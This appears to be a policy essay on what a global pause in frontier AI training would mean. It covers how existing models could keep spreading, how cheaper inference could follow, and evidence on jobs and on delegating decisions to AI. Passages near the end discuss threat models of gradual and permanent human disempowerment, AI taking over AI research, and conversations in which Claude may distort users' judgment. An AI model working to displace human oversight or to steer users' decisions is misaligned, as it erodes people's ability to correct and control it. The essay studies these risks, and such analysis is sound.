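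*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, AI may not keep behaving like earlier technologies. David Krueger, who wants an indefinite global pause, agrees that these obstacles will matter for the foreseeable future. But he points out that firms could already overcome many of them with enough skilled labor, such as consultants to reorganize the work and lobbyists to change the rules. That labor is scarce, but a sufficiently capable AI could supply it in huge quantities, and in that sense deploy itself. Its copies could share what they learned, so adoption would be much easier at the thousandth firm than at the first.

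Krueger accepts that people could still slow the adoption of such a system through mistrust or regulation, but he doubts they would do enough in time. Competition would speed adoption up, since a firm that adopted the system early would have a large advantage.

If Krueger is right, a pause at the level of present systems would preserve the obstacles that slow their adoption. Existing models would keep spreading, but mostly only as fast as people can reorganize firms, settle legal questions and train staff. Krueger could therefore make similar predictions to Narayanan and Kapoor about a world with a pause, while disagreeing completely with them about a world without one. He has much more reason to want the pause, because he thinks that without it the adoption lag would suddenly collapse.

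However, the boundary between present systems and ones that deploy themselves is blurry. Krueger has agreed that, before AI reaches the level he describes, some obstacles might start to disappear faster than society can adapt. Existing models can write much of the software that connects them to a company's records, but they cannot take legal responsibility for a wrong diagnosis. Adoption might therefore speed up in back offices while hospitals remain cautious.

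In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), Scott Alexander estimates the diffusion gap, which he defines as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it lasts less than 3 years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than 10. He starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them, and halves that because AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way. For comparison, the illustrative curve would reach the same level in about 11 years.

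Alexander thinks adoption could be fast because AI could handle its own installation and train staff. He thinks it could be slow mainly because of regulation, though he notes that regulation delayed even Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years. He also expects AI to surpass the best human experts before it has finished spreading, which would speed up adoption further.

None of today's models can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, so his estimate does not apply directly to a pause that starts now. His 25% chance of a gap under 3 years would be too high for such a pause, because it depends on AI that can manage its own adoption. The 10-year median may fit better, since he bases it on the personal computer, which spread only as fast as people could install it and learn to use it.

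## What can still improve without new frontier training

A released model can become more useful even though its weights stay fixed unless someone trains it further. A firm can connect it to better software, train it a little on the firm's own records, or let it attempt a job ten times instead of once. An adoption curve that assumes an unchanging product therefore underestimates how far existing models could spread during a pause that covers only training.

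### Measuring improvements as if they were extra training

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared improvements of this kind by asking how much extra training would have had the same effect. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain:

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the computation used to train the model, and $C'$ is the computation needed to train a model that does equally well without the improvement. For example, researchers taught Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 20. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% as much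 computation as its original training.

Most of the improvements had a gain above 5. The table shows five of them.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of inference, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on some tests | 0.1% | 1 |
| Asking the model to think step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
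| An agent that plans, remembers and retries | More than 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 |
| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1 |

Davidson and colleagues took these results from other papers and had little confidence in any single figure. An improvement that matches 20 times as much training on one test is less useful than the training itself, which usually improves a model at nearly everything. Developers now build tool use and step-by-step reasoning into their models before release, so researchers could not get the same gains again during a pause that began today. Davidson and colleagues expected researchers to keep finding new improvements and combining them, but did not know how large the combined gains would be.

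### Software around the model

An agent framework is a program that calls a model repeatedly, runs the tools the model selects, and passes the results to the next call. The program can also give the model a kind of memory. For example, an insurer's software could save every correction a supervisor makes and include the relevant ones in the model's input whenever a similar claim arrives. Later decisions would then reflect the corrections without any change to the weights. This partly addresses Patel's complaint that models forget what he has taught them when a session ends.

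Claude Opus 4.5 failed most of the Remote Labor Index even with extra time and applications, which suggests that general-purpose software cannot do much for a model that is too weak for the job. A company that spends several years building software for one kind of work might do better. *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Nobody knows how much of that shortfall better software could make up.

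### Post-training for a particular job

Fine-tuning is the simplest kind of post-training. An engineer gives the model examples of a job with good answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. The insurer could use old claims whose outcomes its auditors had approved.

For some tasks, a model can be trained without human-written answers. In one case described by Davidson and colleagues, models wrote coding puzzles and solutions, a program checked the solutions, and researchers trained on the correct ones. This took about 0.04% of the original training computation. An accounting firm could do something similar wherever a program can check whether the books balance.

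The gains can be very uneven across tasks. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on examples of people following instructions and on human preferences between answers. The compute-equivalent gain was more than 3,900 for following instructions, but many other language tests showed no gain. Such narrow gains matter more for displacement than for a general measure of intelligence, because an insurer's model only has to get better at handling claims.

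A pause could restrict post-training by limiting the computation for each run. The MIRI draft treaty sets this limit at $10^{23}$ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train Grok 4. Post-training with a thousandth of that, the proportion that Toolformer needed, would use five times the treaty's limit. A ten-thousandth would be within it. The limit would prevent broad retraining of the largest models but allow a good deal of training for individual tasks.

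### Smaller models that imitate larger ones

In distillation, developers train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". The student has fewer weights, so each answer takes less computation, and it may do nearly as well as the teacher on the kinds of work those answers cover. A firm that needs a model only to process insurance claims could stop paying for a larger model with abilities it doesn't use.

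Distillation also helps companies catch up with competitors. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese developer MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Distillation is only one possible reason the gap is so small.

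A ban on models more capable than today's would still allow distillation, because a student model does not have to surpass its teacher. Open-weight developers could use the pause to catch up with the frontier. The draft treaty in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would limit them to $10^{24}$ FLOP for each new model. But the paper also predicts that models trained at that limit will be more capable than today's, perhaps much more, because algorithms and data will probably improve before any treaty takes effect.

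### More inference per task

A user can also spend more computing power on each job. If a model succeeds on a fraction $p$ of its attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At Fable 5.2's success rate of 41% on freelance projects, five attempts would give a 93% chance of at least one acceptable result if the attempts were independent. The true figure would be much lower, because a model that cannot edit audio will fail every attempt at a project that requires it. Someone also has to identify the acceptable result, which is easy only when a program can test the answer.

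Limits on training do not affect this channel at all. Its main constraint is cost, so its importance depends on how cheap inference becomes.

### Better chips and serving software

New chips can run an old model faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total AI computing power grew 2.6-fold. The first figure accounts for chips' memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic speed. It is based on chip sales, so it does not depend on anyone training a better model. If that rate continued for two years, existing models could do about 21 times as much agentic work.

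Engineers can also get more out of the chips they have. An agent may work through dozens of steps, each of which depends on everything that came before. Serving software can store the results of calculations for text the model has already processed, so the chip does not repeat them. When the chip's fast memory is full, the software moves the stored results to ordinary memory or a disk. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, tests how well different chips and programs handle this kind of work.

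A cap on chip production would slow the growth in hardware, but programmers could go on improving the serving software.

### Learning by users

People get better at using a model the longer they have it. Some of the gains in the 2023 study came only from changing the prompt. Putting a few solved examples before a question produced a compute-equivalent gain of more than 26 on one set of language tests, but the longer prompts made inference 5 to 50 times as expensive.

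It is hard to tell how much users are still learning to do with existing models, because developers keep replacing them. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. It also found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Better models arrived during the same year, so these figures don't measure what people would have learned to do with the old ones. A pause of several years would be the first good test of how much users can improve without new models.

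The table compares two kinds of pause. A simple ban on larger training runs leaves every channel open, while the MIRI draft narrows several of them.

| Channel | Ban on larger training runs only | MIRI draft | What would close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software around the model | Open | Open for particular applications; might ban research on general-purpose agents | Limits on how firms use models |
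| Job-specific post-training | Open | Open up to $10^{23}$ FLOP per run | A ban on all post-training, which would be hard to enforce for open-weight models |
| Smaller models | Open | Open up to $10^{24}$ FLOP, with inspection of larger runs | A ban on training all but very small models |
| More inference per task | Open | Open on monitored chips | Limits on inference |
| Chips and serving software | Open | Possible cap on chip output and limits on new designs | An end to chip production, though serving software could still improve |
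| Learning by users | Open | Open | Withdrawal of the models |

### How far prices could fall during a pause

The price AI companies charge per token for a given level of performance has fallen fast. Epoch AI found that it fell by more than a factor of ten between April 2023 and March 2025. Elsewhere, Epoch AI reports a decline by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level of performance. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* summarizes a talk that put the decline at a factor of 10 to 100 within six to eighteen months.

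A pause could stop much of this decline in price, which is measured at a fixed level of performance but across different models. When a new small model matches the score of an old large one, the price of that score drops, even if the old model costs as much as before. A ban that kept developers from training efficient new models would prevent such drops, but some could continue if distillation below the frontier were still allowed.

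The price per token can also fall while the price of a finished job rises. According to the same talk, reasoning models use more tokens, and an agent can take 20 to 100 turns on a task. At $10 per million tokens, a model that reads a 5,000-token insurance claim once costs 5 cents to run. If the price falls to $1 per million but an agent rereads the claim on each of 50 turns, the cost rises to 25 cents. The insurer then pays five times as much, though the agent may make a better decision.

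Reported declines in cost per task are smaller than those for tokens. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25% compared with Fable 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company attributes both reductions to a mix of lower prices and better efficiency. Both came with a new model, so they are not evidence of what would happen to the cost of using an old one.

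Better chips, more efficient serving software and lower profit margins could all reduce prices without any new training. Lower margins may have the largest effect at first. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers. With the same customers and usage, it could have cut its prices by about 85% and still covered the cost of serving them, though not its spending on research, marketing and partners. Anthropic would find it harder to keep its margin if competitors caught up with a frozen frontier.

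### Moving computing power from research to customers

The best estimate of how much computing power a pause would free for customers comes from Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27% of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of the year went to serving paying customers. At least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, and up to 7% went to free access for the public.

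If a fraction $r$ of a developer's computing power goes to training and research, and all of it moves to inference, inference capacity grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-r}$$

With 60% in training and research, capacity would rise to 2.5 times its current level. With Anthropic's 66%, it would rise to about 2.9 times, though this figure is a bit too high because Anthropic would presumably keep using Claude to write its own software during a pause.

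The result also depends on which training the pause forbids. The final run that produces a new model takes a small part of the research budget. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai in roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. If Anthropic's share is similar to OpenAI's, a ban on final runs alone would free about 6% of its computing power and raise its inference capacity by less than a fifth. The company could keep running experiments to prepare for the end of the pause. A treaty that also banned most of those experiments would make the takeover of AI research less likely, but it would free far more chips for deployment.

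The effect on the world's total inference capacity would be smaller. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they had used exactly half and moved 60% of it to inference, while everyone else's chips were already running models, the world's inference capacity would have risen by about 43%. The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown by more than that each year. If a pause allowed chip production to continue, new chips could soon add more inference capacity than the chips that developers moved from research.

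Developers would probably find customers for the extra capacity at first. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its computing power. In the spring of 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that the industry as a whole was not buying enough computing power to meet demand. But some of the chips Anthropic freed from research might only replace chips already serving customers. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company's short-term computing came to $5.0 billion in one quarter. Anthropic pays more for this than for long-term capacity, so it might let the short-term contracts lapse and use the freed chips instead.

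AI companies could also move staff and money from frontier training to deployment. Researchers could write serving software, and more engineers could do work like OpenAI's for John Deere. Anthropic's spending on sales and marketing rose sixteenfold in a year while it was still competing to build better models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash on hand at $131 billion, enough to subsidize a lot of software integration and staff training at other companies.

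Governments could watch for this shift if developers regularly reported how they allocate their computing power, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes. Anthropic expects its own measurements to change if the industry coordinates on a slower pace.

### What could limit the shift to deployment

Chips that are good for training are not always the best for inference. Running an agent takes a lot of memory, so two chips that do arithmetic equally fast can run different numbers of agents. Epoch AI built its new measure of inference capacity for this reason. The mismatch is probably not severe, since Anthropic treats its computing power as one shared pool for every kind of work, and reinforcement learning already consists largely of inference.

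Weak demand is a more serious possibility. Some customers may be paying for today's model mainly to be ready for the next one. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that Anthropic's compute commitments would squeeze its margins if demand slowed, and that its customers are free to leave.

But Anthropic's computing commitments also give it a reason to keep selling access to its models. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters finding that about 80% of at least $518 billion in planned spending either could not be canceled or had to be paid regardless of use. A company that has to pay for its chips anyway would rather sell their output cheaply than leave them idle. Weak demand might therefore reduce Anthropic's profits long before it reduced the use of its models.

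Lower prices can lead to much more use. At Vercel, a company that makes tools for web developers, the average price per token fell 13.6% in July while the number of tokens rose 59%, so total spending rose 37% (Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*). Other things may have raised usage that month. Customers who already build software with AI are also likely to respond more strongly to lower prices than, say, a small insurer.

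Over a longer period, a pause could reduce investment. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, more than twice its annual revenue at the mid-2026 rate. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) judged in August that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to such plans, but investors then had good reason to expect better models. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to build AI that improves itself and an admission that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. A long pause would remove that prospect, and investors would be betting on sales of existing models in a more competitive market.

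Anthropic could cut some of its future capacity quickly, because its deals with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, allow either side to leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Chips already in data centers would keep running, because their owners would still want to earn money from them. Inference would most likely be unusually cheap and plentiful for a year or two, and capacity would then grow more slowly than it would have without a pause.

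## How wider use reduces human influence over work and decisions

Cheap and plentiful inference would let AI take over more work during a pause, which could reduce people's influence in two ways. If employers and governments needed less human labor, people would have less bargaining power. Even if people kept their jobs and pay, AI could make more of the decisions. Researchers know much less about this second effect, because payroll records show who works at a firm but not who makes its decisions.

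### From replaced tasks to weaker bargaining power

Wages give people influence because firms make what customers can pay for. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues note in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that about 60% of US GDP has gone to labor for over a century and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI did most of the work, most of the money would go to the owners of the AI systems and of the firms that used them. Firms would then have less reason to make what everyone else wanted.

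Estimates of automation potential give a rough idea of how far existing models could reduce labor's share of GDP. Chopra and colleagues estimate that AI tools can already perform skills worth 11.7% of US wages. If employers automated all of that work, output stayed the same, and the people they replaced found no other paid work, labor's share would fall from 60% to about 53%. McKinsey estimates that nonphysical automation could in theory cover 44% of work hours, which would lower labor's share to about 34% under the same conditions. Kulveit and colleagues worry that labor's share could approach zero, which would require much stronger models and capable robots.

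In practice, many of the people replaced would find other work, sometimes in the same occupation. Suppose AI cuts the labor needed for each unit of output to a fraction $a$ of what it was, and the price falls in proportion. If $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to a lower price, employment changes by a factor of

$$\frac{L_1}{L_0} = a^{1-\varepsilon}$$

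If AI halves the labor needed, employment rises by 41% when the price elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$, is 1.5 and falls by 29% when it is 0.5. Cheaper software might attract many new customers, but cheaper handling of insurance claims doesn't increase the number of car accidents. And if a firm needs no people to meet demand, extra demand creates no jobs there.

AI also creates new tasks. Some Danish teachers now use chatbots to detect homework that chatbots wrote. A new task helps workers only until AI can do it too, so new tasks would probably help them for longer if models stopped improving.

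The effect on pay depends on which tasks AI takes over. If it does the simple parts of a job, employers may want fewer people but pay each of them more for the expert work that is left. If it does the expert parts, more people can do what remains, and pay may fall. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise while AI takes over the early tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do them all. Steady pay today is therefore weak evidence about pay once models are much stronger, though it would be better evidence if models had stopped improving.

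Workers can lose bargaining power even if nobody is dismissed. Before the imaginary insurer bought its model, a strike by the claims staff would have stopped work on all 100,000 of the year's claims. Once the model decides 60,000 of them, a strike would stop only the other 40,000, and managers could wait much longer before offering a raise. Existing models can have this effect wherever much of the work is routine.

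Governments depend on people for taxes, administration and security. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits to a "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar revenue. Such a state has less need to educate its citizens or give them a say, and it can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Existing models are a long way from producing such a state. Even with a labor share of 34%, workers would earn a large part of the income a government could tax. A government would also still need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. AI is closer to replacing people in surveillance, since existing models can read far more messages than any police force could.

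### Skills that nobody learns

Firms and students may stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to replace it, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. Suppose it costs a student $100,000 in fees and lost earnings to qualify as a claims adjuster, and the qualification adds $15,000 a year to her pay. She needs almost seven years to recover the cost. If she expects AI to take over the job in five, she will study something else. Ten years later, an insurer may be unable to hire adjusters and have to rely on an AI model, even if the model never became as good as students expected.

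Employers hire beginners partly for what they will be able to do later, but a beginner who learns quickly can take the skill to a competitor. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) cites a field experiment by Pallais in which hiring an inexperienced worker showed other employers how good the worker was, so much of the benefit went to the worker and not to the firm that took the risk. Firms therefore hire fewer beginners than would be best for society, even without AI. If a model can do a beginner's routine work, firms have even less reason to train beginners.

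This step requires only that people believe stronger models are coming, whether or not they are. A credible pause of several years might weaken that belief.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues updated their study of payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They followed the same group of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure, using the ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

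They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest:

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

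By the same measure the gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, both in exposed jobs and elsewhere. There is little sign so far that employers have used AI to push wages down. Base pay followed a similar trend in more and less exposed jobs, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid work.

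The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of Claude use to separate occupations where people mostly hand over whole tasks from those where they mostly work with the model. For each additional standard deviation of automation, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower among 22-to-25-year-olds and less than 1 point lower among workers over 50. Collaborative use showed no such association for young workers, and was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40.

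One would expect this if AI replaced the work beginners do and helped the people who supervise that work. But exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. The table shows what happens to the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for some of these differences.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth |
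|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 points, on the edge of statistical significance |
| All three | 8 points, not clearly different from zero |

Education makes the biggest difference, but that difference is hard to interpret. AI is good at the formal knowledge that colleges teach, so a decline in graduate jobs might be an effect of AI. Or it might have another cause, such as the pandemic's disruption of young graduates' education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates, 18 and 9 points, as a range.

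Timing is another difficulty, because exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic, when many people could do them from home. Young workers' employment in these jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs, then fell by about 30. A return to normal explains the first 13 points of the fall but not the other 17, which came after November 2022.

The sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs compared with the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the government's American Community Survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results early, descriptive indicators and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

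### Remote work as the cause

Lambert and Schindler think remote work explains the decline better than AI does. Managers find it harder to supervise beginners they rarely see, and beginners learn less when they can't watch experienced colleagues. In one study they cite, engineers who sat near their co-workers got 18.3% more feedback. A firm that moves to remote work may therefore prefer people who already know the job.

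The jobs people can do from home are mostly the same ones that AI can help with. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.77, where 1 would mean they rank occupations identically. Researchers who look only at AI could easily attribute the effects of remote work to it.

To separate the effects of AI exposure and remote work, Lambert and Schindler collected records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They compared changes in the share of new hires who were junior. When they tested the two factors separately, a difference of two standard deviations in either one predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in that share by 2025. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

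The timing fits their account. According to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the share of junior hires began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026) reports similar results for pay from the economist Joshua Mask, who found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earned less than others. He found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

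Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to reproduce Lambert and Schindler's result with their payroll data and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in junior hiring. They also found slower employment growth for young people in exposed jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. They suspect the two studies disagree because they use different data. Lambert and Schindler use online résumés and job advertisements and judge who is junior by position and work history, while the payroll study uses age.

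Neither study settles the question. Remote work doesn't explain what happened to bank tellers well, and the decline that started before ChatGPT makes AI a poor explanation too. Forked Lightning suggests the two causes may be connected. Remote work forced firms to split junior jobs into separate tasks and put the instructions and results in writing, which is also what a model needs. If so, remote work may have caused the early decline and made it easier for AI to cause a later one.

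Lambert and Schindler find their result encouraging, because firms can learn to train beginners remotely. Their data end in 2025, before the models that finish 41% of freelance projects, and they say their evidence does not rule out strong effects of AI on work.

### Small effects in the national figures

Graduates tend to blame AI. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that 5.7% of recent American graduates were unemployed in June, compared with 4.1% of all workers, and that 47% of recent graduates in one survey said AI had already affected hiring in their field. But Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* points out that graduates' job-market advantage had been shrinking since the 2010s. By September 2023 it had already shrunk a good deal, yet only 3.7% of firms said they used AI.

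National unemployment would barely change even if AI had caused the whole decline in exposed jobs. NACE's *The Impact of AI on the Early Career Labor Market* cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas calculation that the national rate would have risen by 0.1 percentage points if every young person missing from the most exposed occupations had become unemployed.

The best evidence that AI has had little effect comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to monthly government records of pay and hours. This let them compare chatbot users with non-users instead of relying on ratings of what AI might do in each occupation. Two years after ChatGPT launched, they could rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models,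 Small Labor Market Effects*, found the same for early-career jobs, the heaviest users, and workplaces that had invested a lot in AI.

The records stop in December 2024, when few firms had AI agents, so they are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 will do. But they show that a technology can spread through offices for two years without changing how much people work or earn. Most employers in these occupations had started chatbot initiatives, workers said the tools made them more productive, and employers changed which tasks people did.

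That finding is reassuring about jobs but not necessarily about influence. Someone who used to decide claims and now checks a model's decisions may have less influence over the outcomes, even with the same hours and salary.

### From advice to delegated authority

Suppose the insurer's model at first recommends a decision on each claim to an adjuster. It is usually right, so after a few months she approves most recommendations at a glance. Her manager notices that she rarely changes one and lets the model settle small claims alone. Some years later, nobody at the firm has decided enough claims to tell when the model is wrong. Each change saved money, and nobody ever decided to hand claims over to AI.

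In January 2026, Anthropic published a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It looked for conversations that could lead people to form a false picture of reality, make judgments that weren't their own, or act against their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in those about relationships and other personal matters. Some users seemed to have sent personal messages exactly as Claude wrote them. Conversations with warning signs of these problems became more common over time, and users rated them more highly than others.

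Anthropic measured potential rather than actual harm because it mostly could not see what people did afterwards. The study covers consumer use, not office use. Still, the high user ratings are worrying, because a company that wants satisfied customers has little commercial reason to discourage conversations they like.

A hiring experiment shows how easily people accept a recommendation. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose between job applicants with help from simulated AI. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, people chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the system favored one race, they favored it too, up to 90% of the time. The participants had less at stake than a real manager, who has to work with the person hired.

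People with more experience don't always follow a computer's recommendation. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a computed risk score before setting bail. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the requirement only slightly increased the number of defendants released, and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. A judge with years of practice and a secure job can disagree with a score more easily than a temporary worker who has to clear 200 applications by five o'clock.

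AI can also influence a decision by writing the first draft. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters that one member had asked ChatGPT to write. He told his colleagues only after the vote. In 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, and later explained that their staff had used AI to draft them. In all three cases the officials approved the text, but they seem to have done less of the thinking behind it than their approval implied.

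Officials sometimes delegate authority to a system that does the job much worse than a person would. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used software called MiDAS to detect fraud in claims for unemployment benefits. It could accuse a claimant of fraud and impose a penalty without any official reviewing the case. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of these fraud findings and found that 93% were wrong. MiDAS was far simpler than a language model, but the state gave it authority because it was cheap and fast. Officials may delegate decisions to existing AI models for the same reasons, even if the models are too unreliable to replace them.

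A study in medicine has measured the last step, the loss of the ability to judge. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centers introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, and the patients or the workload may have changed as well. But the fall appeared within months and among doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

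If skills fade that quickly, a human check becomes less useful the longer a firm relies on it. The doctors could probably regain their skills with practice, but a new doctor who had always worked with AI would have to learn them for the first time.

### Why delegation can outrun job losses

An employer who wants to replace a worker needs a system that can do nearly the whole job, but a worker can delegate any single decision a model can handle, immediately and without asking anyone. This is partly why surveys find that AI use is more common among workers than among firms.

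Delegation also avoids much of the legal trouble that delays automation. A hospital that let a model diagnose patients alone would have to work out who was liable for its mistakes. If a doctor signs the model's diagnosis, she is liable, as before, whether or not she thought about it.

Labor statistics count jobs, hours and pay, so they miss nearly all of this loss of human influence. An official who once wrote 20 letters a day and now signs 100 that a model wrote still counts as one full-time official. A study like the Danish one, which measures hours and earnings, could find no effect even in an office where AI had come to make half the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision. A firm could also record how often its staff overrule a model, and periodically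 test whether they notice errors planted in its work.

Delegating work to a model can increase a person's influence. A claimant who can't afford a lawyer may use a model to write a good appeal, which gives her more influence over the insurer than she had before. A manager who lets a model sort her email may have more time for decisions she cares about. People lose influence when they can no longer tell whether the model is doing what they want, or can't do anything about it when it isn't.

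### Whether the loss could become permanent

If the insurer let its claims staff go, it could still reverse the decision. Handling 60,000 claims a year at an hour each would take about 33 people working 1,800 hours a year, and the firm might need two years to hire and train them. If every other insurer had also let its staff go, few experienced adjusters would be left to teach the new ones, and the first firm to switch back would have higher costs than its competitors. The loss of human influence would therefore be hard to reverse, but not permanent.

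GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, asks how human disempowerment could become permanent even if developers had learned to build AI that always shuts down when told to. Shutting it down might be too disruptive once essential services depended on it. People might also keep a veto over their company's AI but be unable to use it without losing business to companies that never overruled theirs. Companies could agree to use their vetoes together, but each would do best if its competitors went first.

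The argument about competition is weaker for existing models. They still make enough mistakes that a firm often saves money by having someone check their work, as in Infante's translation example. Competition gives firms a reason to keep these checks as long as they save money, which they would do less often with a stronger model.

In a comment on the post, David Manheim objects that people have less control to lose than the argument implies. He argues that even in a democracy, a majority that wanted a company to switch off a data center might not get its way, and that companies ignored laws and power was concentrated before AI had much to do with it. David Krueger, who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that AI has contributed in the last couple of years, and older information technology for longer. He sees the danger more as a continuation of existing trends, while he says his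 co-author David Duvenaud would stress that things change once people become redundant. Existing models can continue those trends, but they can't make people redundant in general.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes gradual scenarios more broadly. He argues that they assume uninterrupted technical progress, a public that hardly reacts, and feedback that only makes things worse. Workers have fought back before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička expects the people AI threatens now to be better at organizing, because many of them are highly skilled professionals.

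He also expects outcomes to differ between countries. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government has tighter control over companies, so AI is unlikely to disempower everyone at the same speed. People may also react before the technology arrives, so a prediction of disempowerment could lead them to prevent it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI provokes a response strong enough to redirect AI's development or use.

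A global training pause would be a good example of such a response. By stopping progress, it would answer half of his objection but leave the other half. People angry enough to stop the training of new models might or might not be willing to give up the ones they use every day.

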